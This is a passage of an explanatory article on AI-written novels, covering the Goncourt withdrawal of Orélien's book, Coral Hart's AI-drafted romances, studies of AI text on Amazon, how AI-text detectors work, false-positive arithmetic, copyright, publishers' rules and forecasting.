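Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* follows a man who flees gang violence in Haiti and travels to Canada. *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026) reports that the Académie Goncourt chose it on 2 September as one of 16 novels in contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, and removed it on 25 September. The novel had already won several awards, according to Digital Trends' *France's top literary prize drops a bestselling novel*.

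The accusation that Orélien had written almost the whole novel with AI came from an anonymous account on X. The account's owners ran passages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified nearly all of the text as machine-written. The academy concluded that the book was "in all likelihood, very largely the product of artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Straits Times' *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims*. Its president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision in October, saying in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that everything pointed the same way regardless of the detector.

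Orélien denies using AI and said in September that he was preparing a file to prove he had not. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegations.

The academy also cited accusations of plagiarism, which Orélien disputes, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) makes clear that these accusations concern his earlier work, and two of the texts date from 2012 and 2013. The accusations may affect how far people trust him, but texts written a decade before ChatGPT can't show that AI wrote this novel.

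If the academy is right, a jury of established writers judged a largely AI-written novel one of the year's 16 most promising. It removed the book over suspected AI use, not because it had changed its mind about the writing.

### Hundreds of romances

Coral Hart, a pseudonymous South African romance writer, openly says that AI drafts her books. In an AFP interview published in The Straits Times as *370 books in 20 months*, she counted 371 titles since February 2025, about one every day and a half. She supplies the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her software drafts the whole book in one sequence. AI then revises the plot and fixes continuity errors, such as a change of eye colour. A human proofreader then removes remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

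The model therefore writes nearly all of the text, but one person plans each book and another corrects it. Hart had also worked in publishing for 14 years, so she knew what romance readers buy. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* summarises a New York Times report in which one of her programs produced a complete novel in about 45 minutes during an interview.

Her sales are harder to establish. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues cite a report from February 2026 that she had sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels, about 250 copies each. In October she estimated that she had sold more than a million books. Even if all of those sales came from the 371 titles, the average would be about 2,700 copies each. The two totals may cover different periods and formats. One of her novels reached Amazon's top 100.

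### How many Amazon books contain AI text

The most widely quoted estimate of how common AI-written books are comes from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 48,193 English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, ran a 1,000-word preview of each through Pangram, and weighted the results to represent all releases. The share of books containing AI text was close to zero until 2022 and exceeded half in 2025.

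A book "contained" AI text if Pangram rated its preview as anything other than fully human. This definition would include a travel guide with an AI-written introduction even if a person wrote the rest, and would exclude a novel whose AI chapters began after the preview. Pangram rated about 95% of the previews as either entirely human or entirely AI.

The headline figure also covers every kind of book, and fiction's AI share was below average. Of the 30 categories in this study, travel and computing had the highest AI shares and romance had the fourth-lowest, although The Week said that AI writing is most common in popular genres such as romance.

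Chakrabarty and colleagues examined 14,419 complete self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles with almost no sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. The team split each chapter into short passages, used Pangram to label them, and calculated the share not labeled as human-written.

| Share of the text flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
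|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| More than 50% (included in the row above) | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

Books with a lot of AI text make up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but some sell very well. The most successful one earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year. Books with more than 25% AI text accounted for almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about a fifth by the second quarter of 2026.

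Weak average sales don't prove that readers dislike AI prose. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and release month. When they compared books by the same author, however, the gap shrank by 60–65%, because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. A later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replaces "quality" in the title with "usage", which better describes what a count of ratings measures.

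### How AI-text detectors work

A modern detector is usually a neural network trained on many passages known to be written by people or by language models. It uses statistical differences in word choice and sentence structure to estimate how likely a new passage is to belong to each group. Pangram divides a long text into windows and labels each one separately. A score of 60% for a novel can therefore mean that the program flagged 60% of the windows, not that there is a 60% chance AI wrote the book.

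Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flags 0.04% of human texts as AI (false positives) and misses 0.14% of AI texts (false negatives), based on 566,745 texts. These are the maker's own figures and cover 15 kinds of text, so the rates for novels, and especially for French novels such as Orélien's, could differ. In an independent comparison, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

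Other AI detectors can be much less reliable. The Week describes an aspiring novelist whose manuscript Originality.ai rated as certainly AI. After he deleted a few sentences, the program rated it as 100% human.

Reimers and Waldfogel's sample provides the nearest thing to an error rate for books. Pangram flagged almost none of the 9,923 sampled books from 2020 to 2022, nearly all released before ChatGPT, so it evidently doesn't misclassify large numbers of ordinary books as AI-written. The test used short previews, and the paper doesn't give an exact rate.

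### What a positive result means

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few of the books it checks contain AI text. Suppose that a publisher checks 10,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 99% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones would give:

AI manuscripts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

human manuscripts flagged: 9,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50

chance that a flagged manuscript is AI = 99 / (99 + 50) ≈ 66%

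One in three flagged authors would be innocent. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors and other shares of AI manuscripts. The first row uses the maker's error rates for Pangram, and the other rows assume the detector catches 99% of AI texts.

| False-positive rate | AI wrote 1% of manuscripts | AI wrote 10% | AI wrote 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |
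| 2% | 33% | 85% | 98% |

The right column for a disputed novel depends on how the book came under suspicion. If readers noticed odd prose and then tested the book, AI text was already fairly likely before the test, and a positive result is strong evidence. If someone tested hundreds of new novels and published only the positive result, the first column is a closer fit.

A detector is also more likely to raise at least one false alarm in a longer book. If a human-written novel has 300 windows, each with an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%. Some of the books in the "up to 25%" group may therefore contain no AI text. Independent errors would almost never push a human-written novel above 25%, but errors may not be independent, because an author whose style resembles a model's could trigger the detector on every page.

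For the same reason, agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. If they were trained on similar examples, they may all misclassify the work of the same unusual writer.

### Why a score doesn't settle authorship

Even a correct score doesn't show who used the AI or what they used it for. If Ballard's explanation is true, a detector could flag much of *Shy Girl* even though she wrote the original draft herself. A model that polishes every sentence of a human manuscript can leave its patterns throughout, even though the plot, characters and scenes remain the author's. Conversely, an AI draft may score low if a person rewrites it thoroughly enough, even though the AI invented the story.

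Yaktu reports that the maker of Pangram has no doubt that Orélien's text contains AI-generated writing, but acknowledges that the result is statistical and somewhat uncertain. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, says that a detector's result should never be the only reason to withdraw a book.

Evidence about the writing process is more informative. In May 2025, readers found what looked like leftover AI instructions in published novels by three fantasy romance authors (IBTimes UK's *AI Prompts Left in Print?*), and some of them acknowledged using AI for brainstorming or light editing. Writers accused of using AI can show their drafts. In November 2026, a novelist whose agent had reportedly dropped her told the trade magazine The Bookseller that she had drafts, handwritten notes and research (*Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). Early drafts help, but they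 can't rule out that a model rewrote the book later. Similarly, Falade's messages from 2021 show that he was working on the book before ChatGPT, but not how he produced the final version.

### What disputed books reveal about AI's ability

If AI did write most of Orélien's or Falade's disputed text, then AI-assisted prose has gotten past professional readers, met the standard for a publishable novel and come close to the standard for a prize.

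Neither case would show autonomous generation, however, because nobody outside knows how much the author planned, selected or rewrote.

The number of rejected AI manuscripts is also unknown. Two literary agents told Dorn that they were receiving more AI-written submissions, and those were only the ones they recognised. The novelist Lincoln Michel says in the Substack discussion that many imprints have quietly pulled books or had authors rewrite them because of AI use. The public cases could be rare exceptions or a small part of a much larger number.

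Hart's method, by contrast, is known in some detail and comes much closer to autonomous generation, but her books don't have to be accepted by an agent, an acquiring editor or a jury. No public case yet combines a documented, autonomous method with acceptance by professional readers who didn't know the book's origin.

### How copyright and publishers' rules affect forecasts

American copyright law discourages publishers from buying an autonomously written novel. Reimers and Waldfogel quote the US Copyright Office's position that AI output qualifies for protection only where a person has determined "sufficient expressive elements", and that writing prompts isn't enough. A publisher that paid $2 million for such a novel might be unable to stop a competitor from reprinting the text. AI-assisted books are less of a risk because a novelist who arranges or substantially rewrites AI output can hold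 copyright in that contribution. As of May 2025, British law protected computer-generated works for 50 years.

Most publishers also require authors to affirm that their work is original, and many in the industry now interpret this as a ban on AI-generated text. Enforcement is uneven. Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, while Simon & Schuster kept a seven-figure deal for another formerly self-published novel after similar allegations. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to it, even if they have edited it heavily, but doesn't tell customers.

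These rules and readers' attitudes give authors good reasons to hide their use of AI. Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes openly AI-generated novels, told the New York Times that such books sell "just fine" if nobody knows. Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it. The Decoder reported that in a survey of more than 1,200 authors, about a third used generative AI for plotting, outlining or writing, and most of them didn't tell their readers.

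Concealment doesn't affect the researchers' bestseller task, which asks only about feasibility, but it can keep a prediction market from resolving to "yes". Suppose, purely for illustration, that a largely AI-written novel has a 60% chance of reaching the New York Times list by 2030, and that its origin has a 40% chance of becoming public if it does:

0.6 × 0.4 = 24%

A trader could reasonably put the chance of a "yes" at 24% while thinking that such a bestseller will probably exist. False accusations could make a "yes" more likely if whoever settles the question relies on a detector. The outcome would also depend heavily on the share of AI text that the question requires. Among the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced the AI books' share of sales from 12.1% to 7.9%.

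Prizes are even harder to win for an openly AI-written novel. The Goncourt academy said it removed Orélien's book partly to make clear that it doesn't endorse texts generated with AI's help. If other juries take the same position, a model could write a prize-calibre novel and never win a major prize unless someone concealed its origin. Prize results would therefore be a much worse test of the writing than an experiment in which jurors agree to judge human and AI novels without knowing which is which.
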